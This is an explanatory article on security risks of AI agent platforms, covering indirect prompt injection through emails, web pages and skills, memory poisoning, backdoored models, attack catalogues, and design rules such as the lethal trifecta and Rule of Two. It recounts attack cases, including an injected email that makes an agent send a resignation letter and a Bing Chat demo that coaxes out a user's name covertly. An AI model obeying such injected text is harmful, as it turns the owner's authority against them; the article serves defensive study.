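# Security risks of AI agent platforms and how security researchers assess them

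## What an AI agent platform is and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. For example, an agent can open a restaurant's website and move a dinner reservation, while a chatbot can explain how to do it. An AI agent platform is the software and services around the agent, including the program that runs the loop, the tools, add-ons, memory, connected accounts and often a marketplace for extensions. These platforms have become a separate subject in computer security because they read text written by strangers, hold private data and act in their users' names.

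The definition comes from the software developer Simon Willison. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a study of open-source agents, because it covers the three parts every such system has: a model that selects actions, tools that carry them out, and a control loop that drives progress toward the goal.

### The parts of a platform

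A tool is a program that the agent can call with set arguments, such as sending an email, searching the web or running a command. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. Hostile text mostly enters through retrieval tools, and most damage happens through execution tools. But a retrieval tool that fetches web pages can also leak data, because the address it requests can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

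A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a new task. By May 2026, marketplaces offered more than a million skills. The model reads the instructions and chooses which tool calls to make at run time, so a skill is not the fixed workflow people often take it for. The same skill can lead to different calls depending on the task, the model and whatever else is in the context. Pirch and colleagues consider this unpredictability a security problem in itself, since nobody can tell what a skill will do by reading it.

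The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. To let agents use a service, a developer builds an "MCP server" for it, which users of Anthropic's Claude see as a connector. Newer agents increasingly bypass MCP by integrating tools directly. Researchers once assumed that agents would act almost exclusively through MCP, which would have given defenders a single place to enforce rules.

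The gateway receives incoming messages and checks whether the sender may address the agent. Memory is text kept between sessions. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, it consists of text files, with long-term lessons stored separately from daily notes. The context is all the text that the model receives at one step. Models accept only a limited amount, so platforms periodically compress the context into a summary. A sentence planted by an attacker can remain in the summary and end up in memory.

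### One request through the loop

The running example is an assistant that reads its owner's email and the web, keeps a memory, and can send messages in the owner's name. Through a messaging app, the owner asks it to go through the unread mail, summarise what matters, and answer anyone who asks about Thursday's meeting.

1. An event arrives. The gateway checks that the message comes from the owner's account and lets it through. A scheduled job or a signal from another service can start the loop just as well.
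2. The runtime, the program that runs the loop, assembles the context. It joins the agent's standing instructions, relevant memories, the descriptions of tools and skills, and the conversation so far into a system prompt, and puts the owner's request after it.
3. The model picks a tool. It outputs a structured request to list the unread mail, which the runtime parses and carries out.
4. The result returns to the context. The runtime appends the text of the emails to the same list of messages that already holds the owner's request.
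5. The loop repeats. The model receives the longer list and produces the next step: open an attachment, look up an address on the web, send a reply. When the model signals that the task is complete, or the runtime reaches its step limit, the gateway delivers a final answer to the owner.

The *Agent loop* page in the documentation for OpenClaw, the most visible open-source agent platform, divides the same sequence into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. In larger systems, one model may plan the steps while another executes them, but the cycle stays the same.

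An agent's runtime keeps a message list *M*, which starts as [system prompt, user request]. On each pass, the model computes *x* = LLM(*M*), and the runtime appends *x* to *M*. If *x* is a tool call, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result as well. The model's only input is *M*, which after a single pass can contain both the owner's words and strangers' words. *M* also contains material that the owner may never see, since many platforms hide tool results and intermediate steps from the chat window.

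### How a hostile email turns the assistant

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the danger with a hypothetical case. A stranger sends the owner an email containing instructions for the assistant to drop its current task and forward the owner's tax documents to an outside address.

The gateway offers no protection here, because the stranger never contacted the agent and the owner's request was legitimate. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, another page of its documentation, warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, any email, web page or attachment it reads can carry hostile instructions. At step 4 the runtime appends the stranger's text to *M*. If the model then follows the instructions in that text, the next tool call searches the mailbox for tax documents and the one after that sends them. Both calls are well formed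 and run with the owner's permissions, so to the mail provider it looks as though the owner sent the message.

OpenAI's testers trained a model to find attacks of this kind, and it produced one that worked. The model planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

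Sending a message is only one way for the attack to end. The hostile text might make the assistant save a false "fact" to memory, such as a new bank account for a regular supplier, and the harm would come weeks later in a session where nobody opened the original email. Or the assistant's answer might contain a web link with private data in its address. If the chat program fetches links automatically, the data leaves without any call to the send tool. Kim and colleagues also list attacks that contain no instruction. A forged account number in an invoice is just data, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect it.

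### Why prompt injection is possible

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it direct when the attacker's text is in the user's input, and indirect when it is in content the agent reads, as in the email above. The term dates from 2022, but the underlying weakness is much older than language models. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to a weakness in the telephone network before the 1980s. The network carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could control the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

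Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. That flaw also has a fix. A programmer can send the command and the data separately, and the database will then never execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data. He proposes regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them.

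Developers use role labels to separate the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and tool output, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each role label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the text was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on the activations.

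They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening. For correctly labelled passages of the model's own reasoning, it gave "reasoning" an average probability of 85 percent. With all the labels removed, the figure was 83 percent. With the entire conversation labelled as user text, it was still 85 percent, and "user" got only 2 percent. The style of the text outweighed the label. This also happened with the labels that matter for the email assistant. In three models, text that sounded like a user but had the tool label registered as user text with a probability of 79 to 88 percent.

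Attacks that cause more of this confusion also succeed more often. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the attacks that caused the least confusion to 70 percent for those that caused the most. This correlation alone doesn't show that confusion causes the failures, but a further experiment supports that explanation. When Ye and colleagues reworded a set of hostile texts to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Measuring internal activations requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat these measurements on the leading closed models.

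David C's account therefore needs a small correction, because the labels do leave a weak trace. Marking untrusted content helps for this reason, but it does not solve prompt injection. OpenClaw, for example, wraps fetched content in markers that label it as external and untrusted. According to its documentation, newer models resist injection substantially better than older ones, but the problem is not solved. OpenAI expects that it may never be fully solved.

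### The main types of platform in late 2026

Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven scales of flexibility. The number of ways an attacker can get in depends on how much outside data the agent accepts, whether it keeps memory and which tools it may use. The damage a successful attack can do depends on how sensitive the data is, how wide a range of actions is permitted and how rich the user interface is. The seventh scale is how freely the model can set its own workflow, which affects how easily an attacker can redirect it. The email assistant scores high on nearly all seven scales, as do most products that people now buy or install as personal agents.

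Self-hosted agents run on a machine that the user controls. A typical example is OpenClaw, first published in November 2025 and formerly named Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Its users choose the underlying language model, talk to the agent through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and grant it whatever permissions they like. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* stresses that OpenClaw does not require human approval for individual actions. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also describes running shell commands without approval prompts as the intended default for a single trusted operator.

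Pirch and colleagues sort OpenClaw and its many imitators into four groups. Vanilla variants, including OpenClaw itself, are designed to offer the most features. Security variants such as IronClaw have fewer features in exchange for stronger isolation, and run many of their tools inside a sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach). Minimalistic variants keep the code short enough for a person to audit. The core loop of Nanobot, for example, has fewer than 6,000 lines. Wrapper variants run an unmodified agent inside a restricted environment, as Nvidia's NemoClaw does with OpenClaw.

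Hosted personal agents run on the maker's computers. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* describes two from September 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which each work from their own cloud computer and connect to services such as email and calendars. They can run on schedules and build a long-term profile of the user. People give such apps their email logins and credit card details, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. The maker sets the defaults and can fix a flaw for all users at once, but a single flaw can also affect them all, and outsiders cannot read the code to look for it.

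Browser agents click and type inside the user's browser, often on sites where the user has already logged in. Because these agents process arbitrary web pages, Kim and colleagues rate them as particularly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection and data theft. OpenAI limits the damage the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser can do by barring it from running code, downloading files, installing extensions or accessing other apps on the computer. These restrictions don't stop it from sending an email through a webmail page.

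Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read and change files and run commands in a software project. Their main dangers are unauthorised code execution and tampering with the project's files. These agents are becoming less niche. By July 2026, more than 5 million people used Codex each week. That month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced a general office agent that includes the same technology.

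Finally, agents interact with each other on some sites. The known example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that grew out of OpenClaw's popularity. Every post an agent reads on such a site is text from a machine that somebody else controls.

### Classes of risk

- Prompt injection makes an agent follow an attacker's text in place of its owner's request. The text can sit in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or even the description of a tool.
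- Memory poisoning plants false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory, where it affects later sessions.
- Malicious add-ons are skills, tools or MCP servers that an attacker wrote or took over. In February 2026 the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, as Pirch and colleagues report.
- Stolen credentials (passwords, access tokens, API keys) let a thief use the owner's accounts without going through the agent at all. Trend Micro attributes the exposure of millions of records, credentials among them, to misconfigured OpenClaw installations and unvetted skills.
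- Leakage between users occurs when one person's data reaches another through a shared agent or platform. Meta employees suspected it when Muse sent them bank balances that were not theirs, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*; Meta replied that many of these messages were hallucinations, which is to say invented.
- Spread between agents happens when a compromised agent passes hostile text on to others. By default, OpenClaw lets any tool-using agent outside a sandbox read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway.
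- Agents can exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* tells of a seller whose Muse gave his home address to everyone who made an offer, because he had ticked "allow always" where he meant to allow one message.

Kim and colleagues add resource drain, in which an attacker traps an agent in loops that waste resources, and model error, which attackers can also exploit. For example, some attackers register malicious software packages under names that models tend to invent. The classes overlap in practice. A single email can inject an instruction that poisons an agent's memory, and the poisoned memory can cause the agent to reveal a password a month later.

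### Who assesses these risks

University groups produce most of the systematic studies. Pirch and colleagues work mainly at TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and Kim and colleagues work at Berkeley and other universities. Academic researchers gain publications and reputation from this work, and a broken system makes a better paper than a sound one. They also study systems they can install and take apart. OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public register of software flaws by May 2026, partly because many people could inspect it. A closed product with a shorter public record is not necessarily safer.

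Government bodies can be blunt because they have no product to sell. David C, for example, tells readers to beware of any product that claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Such an agency is probably biased toward caution, since it will hear about breaches it failed to warn of but seldom about useful products that its warnings held back.

Independent researchers work for credit, reputation and sometimes payment. Two of the three people behind the role confusion study have no institutional affiliation. OpenClaw promises to credit anyone who privately reports a vulnerability, but it also lists findings that it closes without action, including prompt injection that does not bypass a policy, a login check or a sandbox. A maker's definition of a vulnerability therefore influences where people who want recognition search and how many flaws the project appears to have.

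Security companies see attacks across many customers, but they also sell products to stop them. Trend Micro's article on OpenClaw ends with several paragraphs on the company's own products, which is a reason to check its emphasis more than its facts. Still, the article is less alarming than it could have been. It says that these products cannot make agents free of risk, and that OpenClaw amplifies known dangers without creating new kinds.

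The makers' own teams have access that no external group can match. OpenAI trained its automated attacker using knowledge of the defences, large amounts of computing power and the target model's full reasoning traces, which the company does not show to outside users. But the company also chooses which results to publish and has an interest in keeping its product attractive. Its statements are most credible when they go against that interest, such as its statement that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. They are least credible when it reports its own progress without figures that others could check.

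## Threat models and short rules for judging an agent's risk

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can do, what needs protection and what the defender trusts. Calling an agent "secure" means little without one. The email assistant could be safe from a stranger who can only send mail but vulnerable to whoever wrote a skill its owner installed.

In their threat model for open-source agents, Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches the agent indirectly, through a messaging channel or through something the agent uses, such as a skill, a file or a website. The attacker knows the source code and default settings, including tool names and log locations, which is realistic because anyone can download the code. The attacker does not control the hardware and cannot directly open files on the host machine. Pirch and colleagues exclude the agent's web management page because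 ordinary web security research covers it. They treat pairing, the step that links a person's messaging account to the agent, as trusted and the language model as completely untrusted.

Such choices limit what a study can conclude. Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that someone who impersonated the owner during pairing would defeat every later defence. A test that assumes secure pairing cannot show how hard that impersonation would be.

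### Five kinds of attacker

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have during the attack. External attackers can only alter things the agent may later read. User-level attackers can put text into the agent's input, and internal attackers control some of its components. For a personal assistant, it helps to divide these groups further.

A stranger can attack the assistant with only its owner's email address. Kim and colleagues consider this external attacker the most constrained of the three but highly realistic. The stranger usually can't see the assistant's standing instructions or watch it work, so they learn little from a failed attempt. But sending email costs almost nothing, so they can try many different messages.

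A peer is someone the gateway lets through, such as a colleague who may ask the assistant when the owner is free. Markers around emails and web pages don't protect against a peer, because the peer's text arrives as a request and the assistant is supposed to act on some of it. The defender has to decide both who may write to the assistant and what each peer may ask for.

An add-on's author gets text into the context before any email arrives, because the runtime loads the descriptions of tools and skills along with the system prompt. Many add-ons also run code. *Agents of Chaos*, a review of the attack literature (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), counts hostile instructions and hostile code as separate attacks even when they come in the same package, because they work by different mechanisms. Pirch and colleagues describe a skill that changes the list of folders where the computer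 looks for programs, so that calling a trusted tool by name runs the attacker's program instead. Inspection before installation gives limited protection, because some tools behave well under inspection and change afterwards.

The attacker can be another user of the same agent, who has a legitimate account but no right to the other users' mail. An office that shares one assistant therefore has to protect colleagues from each other, and Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each person a separate session store and workspace. A threat model with only one user omits this attacker. OpenClaw's defaults, for example, are designed for a single trusted operator, so sharing an installation breaks an assumption its security depends on.

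The model itself can also be the source of an attack. Someone may have planted a backdoor during training that a trigger phrase later activates. Kim and colleagues place this among the internal attacks, which they rate as the most severe and the least practical. A model can also relay a stranger's instructions or make a destructive mistake on its own. In all three cases, the runtime receives the same thing, a well-formed request for an action the owner didn't want.

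An attacker who starts in one of these positions can move to another. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning as an internal attack, in which the attacker manipulates the memory directly. But a stranger can get the same result by sending an email that makes the assistant write to its own memory, as researchers showed in 2023.

### Indirect prompt injection

Early researchers of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They argued that processing text retrieved from outside an application is comparable to running a stranger's program.

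To test the idea, the researchers built a mock assistant much like the running example. It could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up addresses and store notes. They prepared all the content it used, and it was not connected to real systems. In one demonstration, a hostile email made the assistant look up contacts in the address book and forward the same email to them, so the prompt acted as a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself.

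In another demonstration, a hostile text made the assistant save part of the attack to its memory. The researchers then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. Reading it put the assistant back under the attacker's control. The payload only made the assistant talk like a pirate.

Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. They instructed it to get the user's real name and to persuade the user "without raising suspicion", but didn't specify any tactics. When a tester mentioned being a journalist, the chatbot asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Later it offered a link with a code "based on your name", which would have sent the name to the attacker.

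Their list of threats covers information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. They sorted threats by harm instead of technique so that the list would stay useful as techniques changed, and this has worked well. The list includes harms that later rules leave out, such as an assistant hiding certain emails from its owner or summarising them falsely.

The demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but not how often they succeed. Some conditions also favoured the attacks. For Bing Chat, the researchers placed the instructions in a page already open in the browser, so they did not need a search engine to find it. Their attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

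### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", later proposed a check for data-theft risk that users can apply without technical training. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can make it fetch private data and send it out.

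The email assistant has all three if it can read and send mail. Web requests, images and links also count as outward communication.

Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether. He notes that makers have fixed nearly all the leaks reported in their own products, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Users who combine tools from different makers don't get these fixes, because no maker is responsible for the combined system. A single add-on can also provide the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish what it found through a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

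Willison also rejects filters as a substitute. Vendors advertise products that catch 95 percent of attacks, which he writes is a failing grade in web security. A filter that stops 95 percent of random spam is useful, but his reasoning depends on a persistent attacker, who can rewrite an email until it passes.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta from data theft to other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

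- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, or some other reliable check.

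Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The developer can remove [B] by running the assistant in an environment without sensitive data, which makes sense for testing but not for managing someone's mail. To remove [C], the developer can let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

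An agent may also switch between pairs during a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. It must lose that ability first and never regain it, because the attacker's text may still be in its context after the switch.

### The confused deputy

An older idea explains why these combinations are dangerous. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file,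 but the compiler had it, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". Its authority came partly from the user who ran it and partly from the system, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular write. His team tried adding a command to switch between them, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept growing. He preferred to use a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not name it as a target.

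The email assistant follows the stranger's instruction using the owner's authority. Capabilities would help to some extent. If the owner's request about Thursday's meeting gave the assistant permission only to answer emails asking about it, an attempt to send tax documents to a new address would fail. But while Hardy's programmers knew which write was for statistics and which was for the user, and lacked only a way to express it, a language model may not know whose instruction it is carrying out. This is why David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called it *inherently* confusable.

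OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also tells security teams that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, and that they must verify whom the agent is acting for.

### Where the rules disagree

The three framings give different results when the email assistant changes slightly. The table applies each framing to five versions of the assistant. The confused deputy framing concerns authority and has no pass/fail criterion, so its column records whether an attacker could misuse the owner's authority.

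| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Owner's authority open to misuse? | A harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, sends to anyone | All three present | All three: needs supervision | Yes | Tax documents go to a stranger |
| Reads all mail, can delete it, has no outward channel | Two of three | All three: needs supervision | Yes | The assistant deletes a contract |
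| Reads all mail, only writes summaries for the owner | Two of three | [A] and [B]: allowed | Hardly | A false summary |
| Reads mail only from friends, sends to anyone | Two of three | [B] and [C]: allowed | Yes, through a friend's account | A worm arrives from a friend |
| Reads all mail, sends only to known contacts | Outward channel mostly closed | [A] and [B]: allowed | Yes | A resignation letter goes to the boss |

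The assistant that can delete mail shows the main gap in the trifecta, because a stranger can use it to destroy a contract without any data leaving the mailbox. The loss of Hardy's billing file was the same kind of damage. In a November 2025 post, Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can cause worse harms. He welcomed the Rule of Two because "change state" covers those harms.

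*Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, closes the same gap by renaming the three conditions authority, exposure and action. Action includes anything irreversible. Its example is an OpenClaw agent that regularly reads Moltbook, the social network for agents. A hostile post could make the agent copy an instruction into its own list of recurring tasks. On every later run, the agent would treat that instruction as coming from its owner.

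The Rule of Two also has gaps. Meta suggests friends as trustworthy senders, but the worm that Greshake and colleagues built spread through the address book, so its next victims received it from someone they knew. Limiting the agent to trusted recipients would also fail in the resignation case that OpenAI's testers produced, because the chief executive would likely be on the owner's list. A human check of the draft would probably catch that letter, but Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

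An assistant that only writes summaries passes both rules, as long as the chat window doesn't load links or images automatically. A prompt injection can still make it tell the owner, falsely, that a supplier has changed its bank account. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from its rule because it considers this a less serious consequence of prompt injection. That is reasonable when the assistant summarizes newsletters, but less so when the owner pays invoices based on its summaries.

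Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with only [A] and [C], which reads hostile text and can change things, may cause harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent, but people applying it still have to decide which systems are sensitive, which can be difficult. For example, an empty mailbox in the owner's name contains no secrets, but anyone who can send from it can deceive the owner's friends.

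Memory causes a further problem because the rule counts properties within a single session. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves a hostile note from it to memory. On Tuesday it handles only the owner's documents and sends replies, so the session appears to have only [B] and [C], but it also loads Monday's note. When applying the rule, developers should therefore count persistent memory as untrustworthy input unless they know where every entry came from.

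### Catalogues of attacks

The short rules concern a few combinations of capabilities. Catalogues aim at coverage, and two are in wide use.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation long known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present ten categories:

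1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

OWASP's list of ten risks is a checklist for builders. OWASP describes it as covering the most critical risks and credits more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these are "not theoretical risks", but their post gives named examples for only six of the ten, and none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of trust. The list therefore reflects expert judgement, which may well be right, more than a count of incidents.

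MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems. Defenders can use it to describe an attack from entry to damage. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques against agents added in October of that year, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and exfiltrating data through its tools. The security company Zenity, which worked on these additions and has a commercial interest in the subject, counts 14 new techniques and subtechniques. Later additions include destroying data through an agent's tools, a harm that the trifecta does not cover.

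ATLAS labels techniques by maturity. One level covers techniques that worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. Another, "Realized", covers techniques that an attacker has used in a real incident. A defender with little time can filter for "Realized" techniques and start with those.

MITRE also looks for steps that many attacks share. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team mapped OpenClaw incidents to the catalogue and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks. In May, MITRE (2026) described code that lets defenders test their own systems by replaying attacks from the catalogue, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

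### 284 attacks and 452 safeguards

The review *Agents of Chaos* (unrelated to a February 2026 experiment with the same main title) covers the research literature and public disclosures up to July 2026. Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources and kept 98, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. They divided the contents into "atomic" attacks, counting two descriptions as separate attacks if the mechanism or the attacker's route differed, but not if only the wording, target model or goal did. This produced 284 attacks in eight classes.

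| Class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and the supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Poisoning of memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 19 | 14 |
| Several agents together | 18 | 12 |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 11 | 4 |

The most useful finding for a threat model is that many attacks do no harm until after the malicious content has arrived. Of the 34 attacks on memory or retrieved documents, 31 take effect only when the agent recalls the planted material, and all 19 backdoors activate only on a trigger. Scanning an email or a skill only on arrival can miss these attacks, because the harm depends on what the agent is doing when the content comes up again.

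The review also collected 452 safeguards. Of these, 247 are meant to prevent an attack, 141 to detect one and 48 to contain the damage. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and 2 concern recovery afterwards, such as tracing what happened and notifying the people affected. An owner who finds a false note in the assistant's memory therefore has little research to help work out what else the note has affected.

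Truong-Le and colleagues then found 660 cases in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed 278 of these, rating coverage as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" means that the safeguard addresses the core of the attack and that the attack rarely succeeds under the test conditions. For an attack that hides instructions in an MCP tool's description, for example, a filter was rated "limited", and a method by which the agent corrects itself afterwards was rated "partial".

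Nobody has tested the remaining 382 pairings. Many may be sensible measures, but a defender can't cite the literature as evidence that they work against the attack in question. Even among the assessed pairings, only 11.5 percent offer strong protection.

The totals are less reliable than they look. Two people coded the sources independently and found 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. When both recorded the same attack, they chose the same class 79 percent of the time, so the classes are fairly reliable, but the total of 284 is much less so. They settled their disagreements by rechecking the sources to reach the final figures. Another team using the same method could easily arrive at 220 or 350.

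### Do agents need new security frameworks?

The organisations behind the catalogues tend to think so. After investigating OpenClaw, MITRE wrote that such platforms open attack paths that traditional security models don't cover, mostly through abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues go further, writing that "the nature of security changed forever" once AI began to act.

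In a 2024 survey of threats to AI agents, Deng and colleagues grouped the open problems into four gaps: unpredictable user inputs over many steps, complex internal execution, varied operating environments, and interaction with untrusted outside entities. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Lazer, Aryal and colleagues argue that most existing controls were designed for short-lived AI systems with a narrow scope or a person in the loop. They argue that agents create risks older frameworks do not adequately capture, such as collusion and failures that cascade from one agent to the next, because agents run continuously, remember, and coordinate with each other.

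Pirch and colleagues, by contrast, see a problem that operating systems have faced for decades. They compare the model to a user who might fall for a phishing email, and the runtime to the kernel, the core of the system that must enforce its rules whatever the user does. They conclude that many agent vulnerabilities can be addressed with established techniques such as isolation and least privilege, though some capabilities remain insecure by design. Irregular likewise describes the weakness that Moltbook exposed as a failure familiar to security specialists.

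The four gaps are weak evidence that agents need a new framework. Web browsers also take unpredictable input, have complicated internals, run on many kinds of machine and load content from strangers, and browser makers have relied heavily on sandboxes and restricted permissions. A better, narrower argument is that, as Kim and colleagues point out, an agent's model decides the workflow while it runs, partly based on text that an attacker may have written. In older systems, a programmer fixes most of the workflow in advance and can keep commands separate from data. Hardy's capabilities can limit what a confused agent can do, but they don't reduce its confusion.

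The two sides recommend many of the same controls. Kim and colleagues call the security problems of agents fundamentally different, but organise the defences around the traditional principle of defence in depth. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege. Old principles seem sufficient for deciding where to put a barrier, but the new catalogues are more useful for finding the places that need one, because an engineer trained on web applications may not think of a tool's description or last month's conversation as a route for an attack.

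### From a list of dangers to an estimate of risk

The owner of the email assistant can judge its risk without attacking it by answering a few questions. Whose text can enter the assistant's context? What can it do with the connected accounts? Which actions send something out or change something, and which of those need approval? What does the assistant keep in memory for later sessions, and who else can write to that memory?

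The trifecta and the Rule of Two don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model follows the instructions in 1 hostile email in 100 and another in 1 in 10,000. Assistants built on the two models would get the same result under both rules. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 1,000 hostile emails, a break-in is practically certain for the first model and about 10 percent likely for the second. Real attempts are not independent, since similar emails tend to fail together and attackers learn from what works.

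The potential harm varies just as widely, since a mailbox full of newsletters and one full of tax returns both count as private data. The catalogues do not establish how likely or harmful an attack is either. A "realized" label in ATLAS means that at least one attacker has used a technique, but does not show how often, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers wrote about, not how often attacks occur or how severe they are. Willison's 2025 statement that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three capabilities was a claim about how the models of that time behaved, and only tests on particular models can confirm or update it.

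## The case for treating the model as an untrusted component

Tests can measure how often particular attacks succeed against a model, but a platform's security doesn't have to depend on the result. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should assume the model can fail at any moment and have other software enforce the rules. The researchers, from Google, NVIDIA, the security company Gray Swan AI and several universities, published this position paper in May and have since revised it.

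Christodorescu and colleagues conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. They do not prove this, but they point to the record of earlier defences. When researchers tried to harden image-recognition models against doctored pictures, attackers kept getting past the defences. The same has happened with language models, where attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten many defences so far without much more effort.

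Treating an agent's model as untrusted means that the agent should stay secure whether the model is excellent, easily fooled or secretly sabotaged. The term does not imply that the model is hostile. An operating system likewise treats every program as untrusted, including the well-behaved ones, so that one bad program cannot harm the others.

The model therefore sits outside the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. The trusted computing base includes the operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and a reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy before it runs. If a hostile email makes the assistant request that the owner's tax documents go to a stranger, the monitor blocks the request, and under this definition no security violation has occurred. The check works the same way if the model makes the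 request by mistake.

### Five principles

Several of the principles are old. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described least privilege and complete mediation in 1975.

- Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. To answer questions about Thursday's meeting, the assistant needs the unread mail and the calendar. It does not need the folder of tax documents.
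- Tamper resistance means that an attacker cannot change the parts that enforce the rules. If the assistant can edit its own list of approved recipients, one hostile email can add a name to it.
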